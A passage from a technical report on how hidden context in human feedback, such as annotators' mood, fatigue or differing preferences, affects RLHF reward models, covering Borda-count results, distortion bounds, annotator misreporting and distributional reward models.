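*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed by simulation that the effect's size was overestimated. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end sessions with short, unfavourable rulings even if hunger has no influence. The order of cases was also not random. Interviews with lawyers and prison staff revealed that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last.

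Nautilus' *impossibly hungry judges* dismisses the finding, arguing that no psychological mechanism could have so large an effect. Mind Hacks' *rational judges not extraneous factors in decisions* (2016) treats the question as unsettled. A smaller effect of meals remains possible, but the parole data can't establish it.

Studies of fatigue in preference data face the same problem. If a platform serves harder or more upsetting prompts late in a shift, the labels will drift even if the annotators are no more tired than when they started.

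### Sunshine and induced moods

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk base part of their mechanism on the theory that people use their current feelings as information when they judge something else. *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) was an early test of this theory. In one experiment, 61 students described a happy or sad event from their lives before rating their well-being. In the more famous experiment, an assistant telephoned people on sunny or rainy days. Those called on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives, but only if the caller hadn't drawn attention to the weather.

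Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the reported difference was 1.7 points on a 10-point scale, more than the gap of about 1.5 between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. An Australian survey with 90,000 observations found an effect of practically zero, and a study of a million Americans found none, even on unseasonable days. Simonsohn argues that several differences in design don't explain why these studies failed to find the effect.

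However, the Australian researchers, Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), report robust evidence in *Subjective wellbeing* that daily weather affects life satisfaction. Both descriptions can be right, because a survey of that size can detect an effect far too small to matter. As Simonsohn says, the failure of the weather result does not refute the broader theory about mood.

Experiments that change people's mood directly have had mixed results. Askim and Knardahl (2021), in *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, used pictures and music to put 67 employees into positive, neutral and negative moods in turn. Mood somewhat affected the answers to only four of 20 questions, including one on job overload and one on support from colleagues. Askim and Knardahl also observe that moods that differ from person to person would add random error to a survey, whereas rumours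 of redundancies could lower the mood of a whole workforce and bias the average.

A sad mood had a clearer effect in *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness*, where it made cues seem less pleasant. People who found the cues less pleasant were also more likely to interpret an ambiguous cue as a sign of punishment. Mood may therefore affect labels more when the choice is close.

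Even the direction of the effect varies. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of the field, describes an experiment in which people in a pleasant room rated their lives more highly but their own housing worse, presumably because they compared it with the room. A distressed annotator might likewise welcome a warm answer or find it grating, so it's risky to assume, as the rater-state hypothesis does, that strain leads everyone to favour validating answers.

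In all of these mood experiments, people judged one thing at a time. The effects might cancel out when people compare two things, because a mood that shifts both ratings equally doesn't change which is higher.

### Choosing annotators by mood

If annotators' states do affect their labels, a developer could send each item to whoever is in the best condition to judge it. Mortágua's master's thesis, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (2025), tested this idea with simulated annotators. A recommender system chose among them using their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and classifying breast-cancer data. This led to fewer labelling errors than selection that ignored mood and fatigue.

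The result depends on Mortágua's assumption that fatigue lowered the simulated annotators' performance, by 2% in some runs and 4% in others. Because tiredness causes some of their errors, a system that knows how tired they are will do better. The tasks also had correct answers. When a tired person chooses the shorter answer in a preference comparison, they may actually prefer it, and there is no correct answer to check their choice against.

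### The missing measurements

Preference datasets often include the time of each label, and some identify the annotator. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, these datasets usually don't directly measure the annotator's state or record their workload, breaks and earlier exposure to disturbing material. PRISM, PluriHarms and the kidney study showed that people contradict themselves, but not whether they did so because they were tired or upset.

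To measure what fraction of labels a given state affects, and how far it shifts them, researchers would need to record the annotator's mood, tiredness, hours worked and previous items with each comparison. Until a company or laboratory collects such data, any estimates will be guesses.

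## What does a standard reward model learn when context is hidden?

Whatever the source of hidden context, a standard reward model learns only from win rates, meaning how often each output is preferred to each of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how the model ranks outputs as a result, and when that ranking matches the ranking by expected utility, which is the average of u(a, z) over the hidden context.

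### The Borda theorem

An output's Borda count is its average win rate against every output in the set, counting a comparison with itself as half a win:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, c), summed over all n outputs c.

The name comes from a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival further down the list.

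Suppose a reward model can give each output any score r and is trained on unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues' main theorem is that the model then ranks outputs by Borda count (BC), so r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When r(a) rises slightly, the training loss changes in proportion to the difference between a's predicted and actual win rates, added up over its opponents. At the minimum this sum is zero, so a's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

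BC(a) = (1/n) Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every output, so an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The reward model gets every output's average win rate right, but it can get individual pairs wrong. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who had it long before anyone applied it to RLHF.

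### When the ranking matches expected utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues split each utility u(a, z) into its average over z and a residual, the amount by which a particular context raises or lowers it. They proved that the reward model ranks outputs by expected utility if the residuals are independent and have the same distribution for every output, as when an annotator misjudges every output by a random amount of the same typical size. The theorem also needs a mild condition on the shape of that distribution, which normal and uniform noise satisfy. Under these conditions, the output with the higher expected utility of any two is more likely to be preferred over any third output, so it has the higher Borda count.

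Being in a hurry and having a lasting preference for short answers both violate the condition, because each affects how a person judges all long answers together. Zhang and colleagues found that length and level of detail were the most common causes of disagreement, so real preference data probably violate the condition regularly.

A standard reward model can go wrong even when most people don't prefer the output with the lower expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this with an example of three outputs whose utilities depend on the hidden context z.

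| Output | Utility in 60% of contexts | In another 30% | In the last 10% | Expected utility | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

Output a beats both b and c 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time. The majority preference in each pair therefore matches the ranking by expected utility, which is a, then b, then c. But b has the highest Borda count because it beats c so often. The last column gives the scores that minimize the loss, with c set at zero. These scores imply that a would beat b only 46% of the time, rather than the actual 60%.

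A developer can avoid this error by training only on the majority's choice for each pair, as many do. Halpern and colleagues point out that the model then ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland voting rule, and so ranks output *a* first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result, that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. But the "majority" is then one person's choice, which may differ from what most people would have chosen.

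### How the other outputs affect the ranking

If the developer dropped c from the example, the reward model would put a ahead of b. Whether c is included therefore determines which of a and b comes first, even though c comes last in every ranking.

The ranking also depends on how often each output is drawn. Halpern and colleagues extend the theorem to any distribution over outputs, provided the developer draws the two outputs in each pair independently. The Borda count then averages over that distribution. In the example, b scores higher than a only if c makes up more than a quarter of the draws. If the developer adds two paraphrases of a, c becomes only one of five outputs. The Borda counts are then 0.54 for a and 0.52 for b, so the order flips although nobody's preferences have changed.

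Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs with close neighbours, but the developer has to decide how to measure closeness.

The theorem also assumes that the model can give each output any score. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every output, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that if the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, there are cases where every annotator prefers one answer but the fitted model gives the other a higher score, which cannot happen under Borda count.

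### Why more comparisons don't help

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can, in general, recover expected utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

The proof needs only two outputs. Output a is worth 0 to everyone. Output b might be worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest, so that its average is +1 and it is the better choice. Or it might be worth 1 to half the users and −3 to the rest, so that its average is −1 and a is better. Either way, b wins exactly half of its comparisons with a, so the algorithm gets the same data and must give the same ranking, which is wrong in one of the two cases.

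Ratings would contain the information missing from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted by least squares to people's reported utilities converges to expected utility, whatever the hidden context. But ratings also vary with the rater's mood and strictness, which cancel out in comparisons. Another option is to record who made each comparison. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) is one of several papers that argue for this over pooling labels anonymously.

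### The college-aid example in numbers

In the example of the college-admissions chatbot, suppose that seeing information about the Pell Grant costs the richer 80% of users 1 unit of utility each, while the other 20% gain 10 each. The expected utility of showing it is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2.

But only 20% of the labels favour showing it. With two options, the reward model can match this share exactly, so the fitted score gap is

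ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39.

The gap would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 units to each poorer student.

Training the policy makes the problem worse. If the penalty strength λ is 1, a score gap of −1.39 cuts the policy's odds of showing the information to a quarter of their starting value. If λ is 0.1, the odds fall to about a millionth of that value. A chatbot that began by mentioning the grant half the time will then practically never mention it, even though the reward model correctly predicts that a fifth of users want the information.

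Now suppose all the labels come from one student. In four sessions out of five, the student is comparing campuses and finds a paragraph about grants mildly annoying, which lowers utility by 1. In the fifth, the student has just seen the tuition fees, and the same paragraph raises utility by 10. Expected utility is still +1.2, 20% of the labels still favour the grant, and the fitted gap is still −1.39. The theorem requires only a distribution over z, so it applies to one person's changing states as well as to a divided population.

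The developer's options depend on what z is, however. Training a separate reward model for each user would solve the problem if z is income, but if z is the student's current worry, the student's own reward model would make the same mistake. It's also easier to justify maximizing expected utility for one person, who receives both the gains and the losses. With many users, someone has to decide that a gain of 10 for one student outweighs a loss of 1 for each of four others.

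### Why extreme utilities count for less

Siththaranjan and colleagues also rewrote Borda count in a form that makes it easier to compare with expected utility:

BC(a) = the average over z of F_z(u(a, z)).

Here F_z(x) is the share of outputs whose utility in context z is below x, with ties counting half, so F_z converts a utility into a percentile. Expected utility averages the utilities, while Borda count averages their percentiles.

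If utilities within a context follow a normal distribution, an output one standard deviation above the mean is at the 84th percentile, 34 percentile points above an average output. Going from two standard deviations above the mean to four adds only about 2 points, because an output at two already beats nearly all the others. Strong likes and dislikes therefore count for much less than they would in expected utility.

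Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, illustrated the effect with outputs numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an output's utility is simply its number. From 0.8 upwards, it is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so its expected utility is still its number. The Borda count rises steadily to 0.9 just below 0.8 and then drops to 0.45. The output numbered 1 has the highest expected utility of all, but it ranks level with the output numbered 0.45. In half of all contexts it beats everything, and in the other half it ties for last place. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on such data, its scores closely followed this pattern. (A distributional reward model would at least mark the outputs above 0.8 as having widely varying utilities.)

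Giving less weight to extremes hurts the students who need the grant, but it can also protect users from a few people with very intense preferences. If 2% of annotators would gain 100 units from seeing their political opponents insulted and everyone else would lose 1, the insults raise expected utility by about 1 unit, but Borda count rejects them. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The same weighting also favours bland answers that nobody minds over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

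### Incentives to misreport

When z is the annotator's identity, training a reward model in effect combines annotators' preferences as votes under Borda count. Borda count is known to encourage tactical voting, so annotators can misreport their preferences to influence the learned reward.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the incentive to misreport preferences. Two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model scores red highest even though most of the group likes blue best. Suppose the three blue supporters still rank blue first but pretend to prefer green to red. Red loses three points to green, and blue wins with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4.

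This consequence of hidden context does depend on whether z is a person or a state. Annotators have an incentive to exaggerate their preferences to outvote one another, but a tired annotator has no incentive to outvote the judgments they made when rested.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied whether a better method could remove the incentive to misreport preferences. They showed that people can manipulate two existing methods designed for annotators with different preferences. In one, a single dishonest annotator can ruin the result for everyone by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

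Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved a limit on strategyproof methods, which are those where no annotator can ever gain by lying. With k annotators, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter may disagree with everyone else, and both options may be bad.

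As a compromise, they then propose estimating a reward function for each annotator and taking the median of the estimates, feature by feature. An annotator who is already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating further. The method is only approximately strategyproof, and it needs enough varied data from every annotator and an assumption about which combinations of features a policy can produce.

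*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies two simpler strategyproof methods, assuming utilities are weighted sums of known features. One picks an annotator at random and follows that person's preferences. In the college example, this shows the grant with probability 0.2, for an average gain of 0.24 units instead of the possible 1.2. The other holds a vote on each query, and a majority vote would never show the grant. Honest labels alone don't help a minority when the labels can't express how great its needs are.

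These proofs show what annotators could gain but don't measure how often they try. Paid workers may not care much what the finished model does. In an ordinary pooled dataset, someone who supplies 1% of the labels for each pair can move a win rate by at most one percentage point. An organized group of users would be a more serious threat.

### Distortion

The impossibility result shows that a reward model trained on comparisons can pick the wrong output, but not how much utility users could lose as a result. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss as a ratio. A method's distortion is the best average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users might get only a third of the best achievable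 average utility.

In this model, utilities range from 0 to 1, and a user with utilities u(x) and u(y) chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The number β sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. If they choose the worst possible output over the best one in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6.

This randomness is useful because people with weak preferences choose less consistently than people with strong ones. In the college example, suppose the grant information has a utility of 1 for poorer users and 0 for richer ones, while other content has a utility of 0.1 for richer users and 0 for poorer ones. The average utility is 0.2 for the grant information and 0.08 for other content. At β = 10, richer users choose other content 73% of the time, so the grant information wins 42% of all comparisons and the reward model ranks it second. At β = 4.6, richer users choose other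 content 61% of the time, so the grant information wins 51% and the reward model correctly ranks it first.

A logistic curve flattens out, however, so it still compresses large differences in utility. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special output, while everyone else slightly prefers the others. They choose the size of the minority so that every output wins half its comparisons. No method can then find the special output from single comparisons, and the average utility it misses out on gives a minimum distortion of

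D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

At β = 4.6, D is about 2.3. The bound applies to any method when each user supplies one comparison, and to most sensible voting rules when users supply more.

| Method | Worst-case distortion | At β = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least D, roughly β/2 | At least 2.3 |
| Nash learning | D | 2.3 |
| Borda count, or RLHF with no penalty | Between roughly β and D², for large β | Between 3.1 and 5.5 |
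| RLHF or DPO with a limit on moving away from the starting model | Can grow exponentially with β | No general upper bound given |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Gölz and colleagues show that in their setting DPO has the same distortion as RLHF. If the developer chooses the two members of each pair together instead of independently, the distortion of both methods can be unbounded at any β.

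The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model's answers. Suppose β = 4.6 and there are three answers, a, b and c. Most users (96%) value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, while the other 4% value b at 1 and the rest at 0. On average, a is worth 0.21 and b only 0.04. But b wins 4.9% of its comparisons with c, while a wins 4.6%, because the 4% of users who like b almost always choose it over c.

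If 99% of the answers drawn for comparison are c, comparisons with c outweigh the direct comparisons between a and b, and b gets a higher score than a. This does no harm if the policy can learn to answer c. But if the starting model almost never answers c and the developer lets it change only a little, training will move the policy from a to b, and users will get about a fifth of the utility they could have had.

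Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is much better than this result suggests. They analysed a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards and found that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the distributions of the comparison data and the starting model's answers, not from RLHF itself. Without the mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. With it, distortion typically grows in proportion to βB, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. If c makes up 99% of the comparison data but only a millionth of the model's answers, B is about 14.

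The reply is convincing for developers who collect comparisons of their own model's latest answers, but less so for those who reuse datasets such as PRISM, whose answers come from 21 different models.

Nash learning avoids the exponential loss without needing the two distributions to match. It searches for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of head-to-head comparisons, rather than scoring outputs. But its guarantee covers average utility over the whole population, not subgroups, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out. In the college example at β = 10, the grant loses a majority of comparisons, so without a penalty Nash learning would never show it either.

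## What data would separate noise, passing states and lasting disagreement?

When annotators split evenly between two answers, what the developer should do depends on why they split. If they all have the same weak preference and choose somewhat at random, the developer can treat the disagreement as noise. If they form two groups with opposite preferences, the chatbot could learn which group each user belongs to. If nobody has a preference, the developer may need to ask a better question. The developer can't distinguish these cases using anonymous comparisons, but other kinds of feedback can help.

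### Three explanations for an even split

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) models a single comparison between two answers. Each annotator has a stable type, Z, which covers anything lasting that affects the choice, including values and how the annotator interprets the task. On any occasion, the annotator may prefer the first answer (+1), the second (−1) or neither (0). "Neither" includes ties, refusals and answers that the annotator can't compare. If the interface demands a choice, the model assumes that an annotator who prefers neither picks each answer with equal probability.

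Let m(Z) be the average response of type Z. Someone who prefers the first answer 80% of the time and the second 20% has an m of 0.6. The model has three main quantities:

- *Average preference* (μ) is the mean of m(Z) over annotators.
- *Persistent disagreement* (τ) is the variance of m(Z) between annotators.
- *Non-binary mass* (α) is the average probability of preferring neither answer.

The first answer wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of anonymous forced choices. This formula contains neither τ nor α, so both can change without affecting the data. Saravanan and colleagues proved that, for a given μ, the data are compatible with every combination that satisfies

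0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²,

and with no others. If the first answer wins 70% of the time, for example, μ is 0.4. It could be that 70% of people always choose the first answer and 30% never do, which makes τ 0.84. Or up to 60% of the labels could be coin flips by people with no preference.

An even split leaves the most room for different explanations. These are the three extreme cases:

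| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical people who choose at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| People with no preference, forced to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With anonymous forced choices alone, any test for telling two of these populations apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however many labels it uses. Asking people the same question twice only distinguishes the second population, the one with camps, from the other two, and a "no preference" button only distinguishes the third from the first two. The developer needs both to determine μ, τ and α. MultiPref, for example, let annotators call a tie, but each annotator judged a pair only once.

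Forced choices can also distort the estimate of the average preference, μ. Suppose 60% of choices come from people with no preference, who pick the longer answer three times out of four because it looks more thorough. If everyone else is evenly divided, the longer answer wins 65% of comparisons even though μ is zero. Saravanan and colleagues show that if the developer doesn't know how people choose when they have no preference, the data don't determine μ either.

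### Asking the same person twice

Repeats reveal persistent disagreement because two labels from one person share the same Z. With labels coded +1 and −1, the product of two labels is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. For two different people the product averages μ². For one person it averages m(Z)², which over the whole population comes to μ² + τ. The rates of disagreement are therefore

between two people: (1 − μ²)/2
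within one person: (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

Persistent disagreement, τ, is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person gives different answers when asked twice. If those rates are 42% and 30%, τ is 2 × 0.12, or 0.24.

This takes a lot of labels for any single comparison. Even if the developer already knows μ, estimating a τ of about 0.2 to within 0.1 takes roughly 370 people who each answer twice. Estimating an average over many comparisons takes only three labels per comparison, two from one person and one from someone else.

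The result assumes that the person's type stays the same between the two labels and that the labels are independent given that type. τ will come out too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, or if they give both labels in the same bad mood.

### When a mood lasts for a whole session

Saravanan and colleagues' model has no separate term for mood, so this report adds one by letting a person's average response differ from one session to the next. Trait variance is the variance between people's long-run averages, and state variance is the variance of a person's session averages around their own long-run average. Let μ be zero, trait variance 0.20 and state variance 0.15, with moods independent between sessions and between people.

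For instance, half the annotators might usually favour long answers and half short ones, and everyone might be patient in half their sessions and hurried in the rest. Those who usually favour long answers pick the long one 92% of the time when patient and 53% when hurried. Those who usually favour short answers pick the long one 47% of the time when patient and 8% when hurried.

| Two labels from | Average product | Disagreement |
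|---|---|---|
| Different people | 0 | 50% |
| One person, in different sessions | 0.20 | 40% |
| One person, in the same session | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 | 32.5% |

A developer who repeats questions only within a session finds a gap of 17.5 percentage points and overestimates the trait variance τ as 0.35, because that figure includes 0.15 of variance from mood. Repeating the questions in a later session gives a gap of 10 points and the correct τ of 0.20. A developer who does both can also calculate the state variance, which is twice the 7.5-point difference between the two gaps.

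Memory could produce the same 7.5 points, because people remember an answer from ten minutes ago better than one from last week. Developers would therefore need to disguise the repeats. The kidney study did this both within and between sessions, so its raw data might already support the calculation.

The time between sessions matters too. If annotators repeat comparisons only two days apart, a taste that lasts six weeks will look like a permanent trait. Repeating the comparisons at several intervals would help, since a rise in annotators' disagreement with their own earlier answers as the interval grows suggests slow change.

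Suppose instead that everyone in this example shared the same state each week. Two people labelling in the same week would disagree 42.5% of the time, compared with 50% for people labelling in different weeks. Comparing these rates would help measure the correlation between annotators that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk had to assume.

### Several labels from each annotator

Even without exact repeats, it helps to know which labels came from the same person. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons can't reveal expected utility, using a case where people always choose what they prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the result to people whose choices are partly random, including those who follow the Bradley-Terry formula, whenever there are at least two outputs and two types of user. The paper also proves that the usual kind of estimator, which minimizes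 an average loss over the data, can't determine from anonymous comparisons how much the utility gap between two outputs varies across users.

Two labels from each person are enough for an approximate correction. Let d be the average utility gap between two outputs, V its variance across users and σ the logistic function. A standard model predicts that the first output wins with probability σ(d). The corrected prediction is

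σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. If half the users have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0, then d and V are both 1. The standard prediction is 73.1%, the corrected one is 68.6% and the true share is 69.0%. The correction is less reliable when users differ more. With gaps of 3 and −1, it gives 55%, while the true share is 61%.

To estimate V, the developer trains another model to predict how often one person would make both of two particular choices. V is approximately the covariance between the person's two choices divided by the square of σ′(d), where σ′ is the slope of σ. Apart from how the labels are coded, this is the same covariance that gives τ in Saravanan and colleagues' model. The two labels can be about different questions, but the model must then generalize to one question asked twice.

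Two labels from the same session are suitable for the correction, because it requires the variance over all hidden context, including mood. A developer who wants to learn a person's lasting tastes needs labels from different sessions.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tested the correction on three groups of simulated users with different ideal answers. Standard DPO favoured a compromise between the groups, while the corrected version favoured answers further from the middle, which had higher average utility.

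The paper also considers much richer data, where one user of every type labels each comparison. If the types are equally common and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a developer can find the best policy by training only on unanimous comparisons. For example, if two types have reward gaps of 3 and −1 between the first and second outputs, both choose the first 25.6% of the time and both choose the second 3.5% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 7.4, and its natural logarithm is 2, the sum of the two gaps. Halving that gives the average gap of 1.

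The drawback is that the developer has to discard the 71% of comparisons on which the two types disagree in this example. The paper proves that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and would find the best policy with unlimited data must discard every disagreement.

In a test with three types of simulated annotators who had different preferences about length, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the average preference from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the researchers resampled the labels for each comparison until all three types agreed, so this result doesn't account for the discarded labels. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores would use all the labels, if the developer can learn each type's preferences.

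### Choosing among three answers

Developers can also learn more from a single anonymous choice by offering three answers. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer differ only in length. In one population, nobody cares about length. In another, half the people prefer longer answers and half prefer shorter ones, with equal strength. Every pair of answers splits 50-50 in both populations. When people choose among all three, the indifferent population picks the medium answer a third of the time, while the divided population picks it 5% of the time if each step in length changes utility by 3 and choices follow the three-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula.

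Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the same kind of opposed population to prove that one binary choice per person can't determine the distribution of preferences, even with infinitely many people. They then apply a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three or more options can. It has several conditions:

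- Each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, such as length and politeness, and choices follow the logit formula.
- The features vary freely enough to separate the effects of different weights.
- People's weights are unrelated to which answers they see.
- The distribution of weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) contains a similar result for a model like Thurstone's, where the utilities of outputs follow a joint normal distribution. Best-of-three choices determine the average utilities and their correlations (once the model fixes an arbitrary zero and scale), but pairwise choices don't.

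These results help to separate consistent tastes from random errors that affect each answer independently. They don't show how long the tastes last.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and an algorithm sorted users into types while training a model for each type. Offering three options instead of two modestly improved accuracy for the opposed personalities, from 52% and 55% to 58%, as the theory predicted. A method given every user's personality reached 76% and 77%. For the third personality, two options worked slightly better.

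Pairwise choices can also be enough if each person makes many of them. The comparisons must vary in as many independent ways as there are features, and the developer must know how likely the person is to make each choice, which a single label doesn't show. A realistic reward model has so many features that few annotators would supply enough labels.

### How long people take to choose

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary in favour of one option. The larger the utility gap between the options, the faster the evidence drifts. If we ignore response times, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

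Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, place the boundaries at +½ and −½. With labels coded +1 and −1,

utility gap = ½ × (average label) / (average response time).

In the college-admissions example, a student who would gain 10 units from the grant information would decide about five times as fast as a student who would lose 1 unit. Response times therefore contain some of the information about strength of preference that comparisons lack.

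Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that one anonymous choice and its response time from each person are enough to estimate the population's average utility gap. This avoids the impossibility result for anonymous comparisons. Preferences can have any distribution within known limits, but the proof assumes that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary. The method estimates that boundary mainly from the fastest responses, so a few careless clicks could cause large errors.

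They tested the method on 98 people who chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Its estimate of the average preference had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of individual estimates, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Estimates from choices alone had already reached 0.993 to 0.994, so there was little room for improvement.

Sun and colleagues gave a small language model, GPT-2, examples of choices between gambles over snack foods and had it predict further choices. With 16 examples, its accuracy for a group of people absent from training was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. Their theory is more demanding than Echenique and colleagues' because it averages labels and response times over many annotators with the same preferences.

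They also say that adapting to a new person from binary labels alone is fundamentally impossible, but their theorem shows only that a simplified one-layer transformer can't always do it. Chidambaram and colleagues' result on many pairwise choices implies that enough varied labels from one person do determine that person's preferences in this kind of model.

Response times are harder to interpret for chatbot answers than for snacks, because reading two long answers may take much longer than choosing between them. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for the time people need to take in the options. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

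A bigger problem is that passing states can change the boundary. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators or over time. Suppose an annotator with a utility gap of 1 is in a hurry and settles for half the usual evidence. They choose their preferred answer 62% of the time instead of 73%, but take only about a quarter as long. Sun and colleagues' formula then gives a gap of 2, so rushing makes the annotator's preference look twice as strong as it is.

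## How do distributional reward models represent hidden context?

A standard reward model can give the same score to an answer that everyone finds acceptable and to one that half of users love and half hate. Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each output a distribution of scores instead. Ideally, the distribution for an output a matches its utilities u(a, z) across hidden contexts z, so it is wide for the divisive answer and narrow for the acceptable one.

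### Two versions and their losses

In the mean-and-variance version of DPL, each output's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that a beats b is the chance that a random score from a's distribution is higher than an independent random score from b's:

P(a over b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As in a standard reward model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's actual choice.

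Suppose the long explanation of the leaking tap has a mean reward of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.6, while the four-line fix has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard deviation of the difference is √(2.56 + 1.44) = 2, so the chance that the explanation wins is Φ(0.5), or about 69%. The loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37 if the annotator picks the explanation and −log 0.31 ≈ 1.18 if the annotator picks the fix.

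If the standard deviations were half as large, the predicted chance would be 84% and the two losses would be 0.17 and 1.84. Narrow distributions therefore lower the loss when annotators agree and raise it when they don't. If 69 of 100 annotators pick the explanation, the average loss is 0.62 with the wide distributions and 0.69 with the narrow ones.

The categorical version uses a fixed list of possible scores, ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 in the 2023 experiments, and gives each output a probability for every value. The predicted chance that a wins is

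P(a over b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) p(uⱼ | b) w(uᵢ, uⱼ),

where w is 1 if a's score uᵢ is higher than b's score uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. If the explanation has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, while the fix always gets a middling score, the explanation wins 60% of the time. A normal curve has only one peak, but a categorical distribution can have one for the people who love an answer and another for those who hate it.

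### How comparisons reveal a spread

A single pair of outputs isn't enough to determine how wide the distributions are. A gap of 1 with a spread of 2 gives the 69% above, and so does a gap of 0.1 with a spread of 0.2. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out the same limit in a related model, where binary choices determine only the reward gap divided by the noise.

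An output's results against many opponents reveal more about the width of its distribution than a single comparison does. An output with a narrow distribution beats nearly all weaker outputs and loses to nearly all stronger ones, while one with a wide distribution wins closer to half the time against both.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the earlier example of outputs numbered from 0 to 1, where each output from 0.8 upwards has a utility of either twice its number or zero, depending on the hidden context. Output 0.9 wins half its comparisons with almost every output below 0.8, whatever the other output's utility. No single score per output could produce these results. DPL correctly gave wide distributions to the outputs above 0.8.

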